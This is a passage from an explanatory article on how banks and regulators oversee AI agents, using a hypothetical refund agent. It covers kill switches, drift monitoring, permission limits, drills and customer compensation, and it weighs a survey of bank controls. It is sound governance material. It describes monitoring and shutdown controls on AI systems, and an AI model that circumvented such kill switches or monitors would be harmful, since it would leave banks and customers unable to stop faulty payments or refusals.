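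In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management that would apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents. Institutions would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Reliance is a useful measure for agents because a bank that has dismissed its refund clerks depends more on its refund agent than a bank that has kept them.

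The European Central Bank (ECB) added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. The guide covers the models banks use to calculate their capital requirements, so it would not apply to a refund agent. For a euro area bank, the EU's rules on technology resilience, DORA, are more relevant.

None of these texts sets a number of days between reviews of an agent like this one. The most concrete shutdown rules in Britain and the EU cover algorithmic trading, not refunds. They require trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately.

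The main practical difference is how a bank classifies the agent. An international bank might list it in the model inventory in London and Toronto but manage it under a separate process in New York. The bank could save work by testing the agent once to the strictest standard, but it would still need separate results for each country if local fee rules or customers' languages differed.

### What do banks have in place?

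A 2026 survey of 300 banking leaders suggests that many banks are a long way from what the OCC describes.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| AI governance is fully operational | 18% |
| Real-time monitoring for drift | 19% |
| No defined kill switches | 42% |

The software companies SAS and Microsoft helped produce the survey. SAS sells tools for governing and monitoring models, and Microsoft sells AI and cloud services to banks, so both could benefit if banks conclude they need to buy more. The figures may still be accurate, but this commercial interest is a reason to want independent confirmation.

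The figures are also approximate. If the 300 leaders were a random sample, the true share without defined kill switches would probably be between 36% and 48%, and the share with fully operational governance between 14% and 22%. The one-point gap between the first two rows is too small to distinguish from sampling error. Respondents rated their own banks, and some may have counted a signed policy as "fully operational" while others counted only a tested system.

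If the 58% of respondents who did not report lacking a kill switch all have one, then at least 39% have a kill switch but no real-time drift monitoring to help them decide when to use it, because only 19% have such monitoring. They may have other signals, such as complaints or staff reviews.

Real-time drift monitoring could also miss the refund agent's 2% fault, so at most 19% of respondents have monitoring that would catch it in real time.

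Anonymous sources gave Reuters a more encouraging picture in November, describing banks that were restricting agents' access and reviewing kill switches. Their account is compatible with the survey, because Reuters reported on work that several large and mid-sized banks had under way, while the survey measured what respondents said they had. Neither the survey nor the Reuters report shows how well the controls work.

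### Having a control and showing that it works

The OCC's sixth pillar, Assurance, is about evidence that controls continue to work. Steptoe advises banks to be ready to show examiners how they approve, test, monitor and control consequential uses of AI. Useful evidence could include test results, limits on autonomous actions, procedures for overriding an agent, and records of incidents and repairs.

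Some of that material proves only that a control exists. A procedure for stopping the refund agent can be clear, approved and up to date, and still fail because the password in it has expired. The table shows what stronger evidence might look like.

| Control | Evidence that the bank has it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | A written procedure and a named person | Times from repeated drills, and the number of payments after the order to stop |
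| Drift monitoring | A dashboard | The time it took to detect a fault that testers introduced |
| Human approval | A reviewer's name on each decision | The share of planted errors that reviewers caught |
| Limited permissions | A list of settings | Records of forbidden actions that testers tried and the system refused |
| Notice of suppliers' changes | A contract clause | A comparison of the notices received with the changes the bank detected |
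| Compensation for customers | A written plan | An independent check of accounts that staff corrected |

#### How much does a drill prove?

Suppose the bank tests its kill switch once a month and it works all 12 times in a year. This is much better evidence than a written procedure, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, as with 12 clean tests of an agent. Lowering that limit to 1% would take nearly 25 years of successful monthly tests.

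The bank could get more evidence by running automated drills every night on a test copy. But the live system may have different passwords, heavier traffic and more connections, so occasional live drills are still necessary. A second, separate way to stop payments would also help. If each of two methods fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, they fail together only 1% of the time. But two switches that rely on the same login system aren't independent, because both could fail when it does.

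A drill should also time the decision to stop, since the agent's owner might be asleep or unsure whether a few complaints justify stopping a service that thousands of customers use.

#### Putting customers right

Compensating customers is a good test of a bank's records, because it is hard to do with a policy alone. Legal 500 reports that after an AI system goes wrong, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have an independent party verify that the work is complete.

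If a different fault made the refund agent wrongly refuse 864 valid claims a day for 30 days, the bank would owe refunds to 25,920 customers. If only 5% of them complained, the bank would hear from 1,296 and have to find the other 24,624 itself.

A bank that kept good records could rerun every refused claim through a corrected agent and have people check the ones where the decision changes. If it kept only the final decisions, it would have to write to every customer whose claim it refused and ask them to apply again. Many would ignore the letter, and the customers who most needed the $80 might not be the ones who replied.

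The independent check can be fairly small. If a reviewer picks 299 affected customers at random and finds that all of them received the right amount, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the corrections are wrong. But the reviewer has to sample from everyone whose claim the agent refused during the fault as well as from the corrected accounts, because the corrected accounts alone would not include customers the bank had failed to find.
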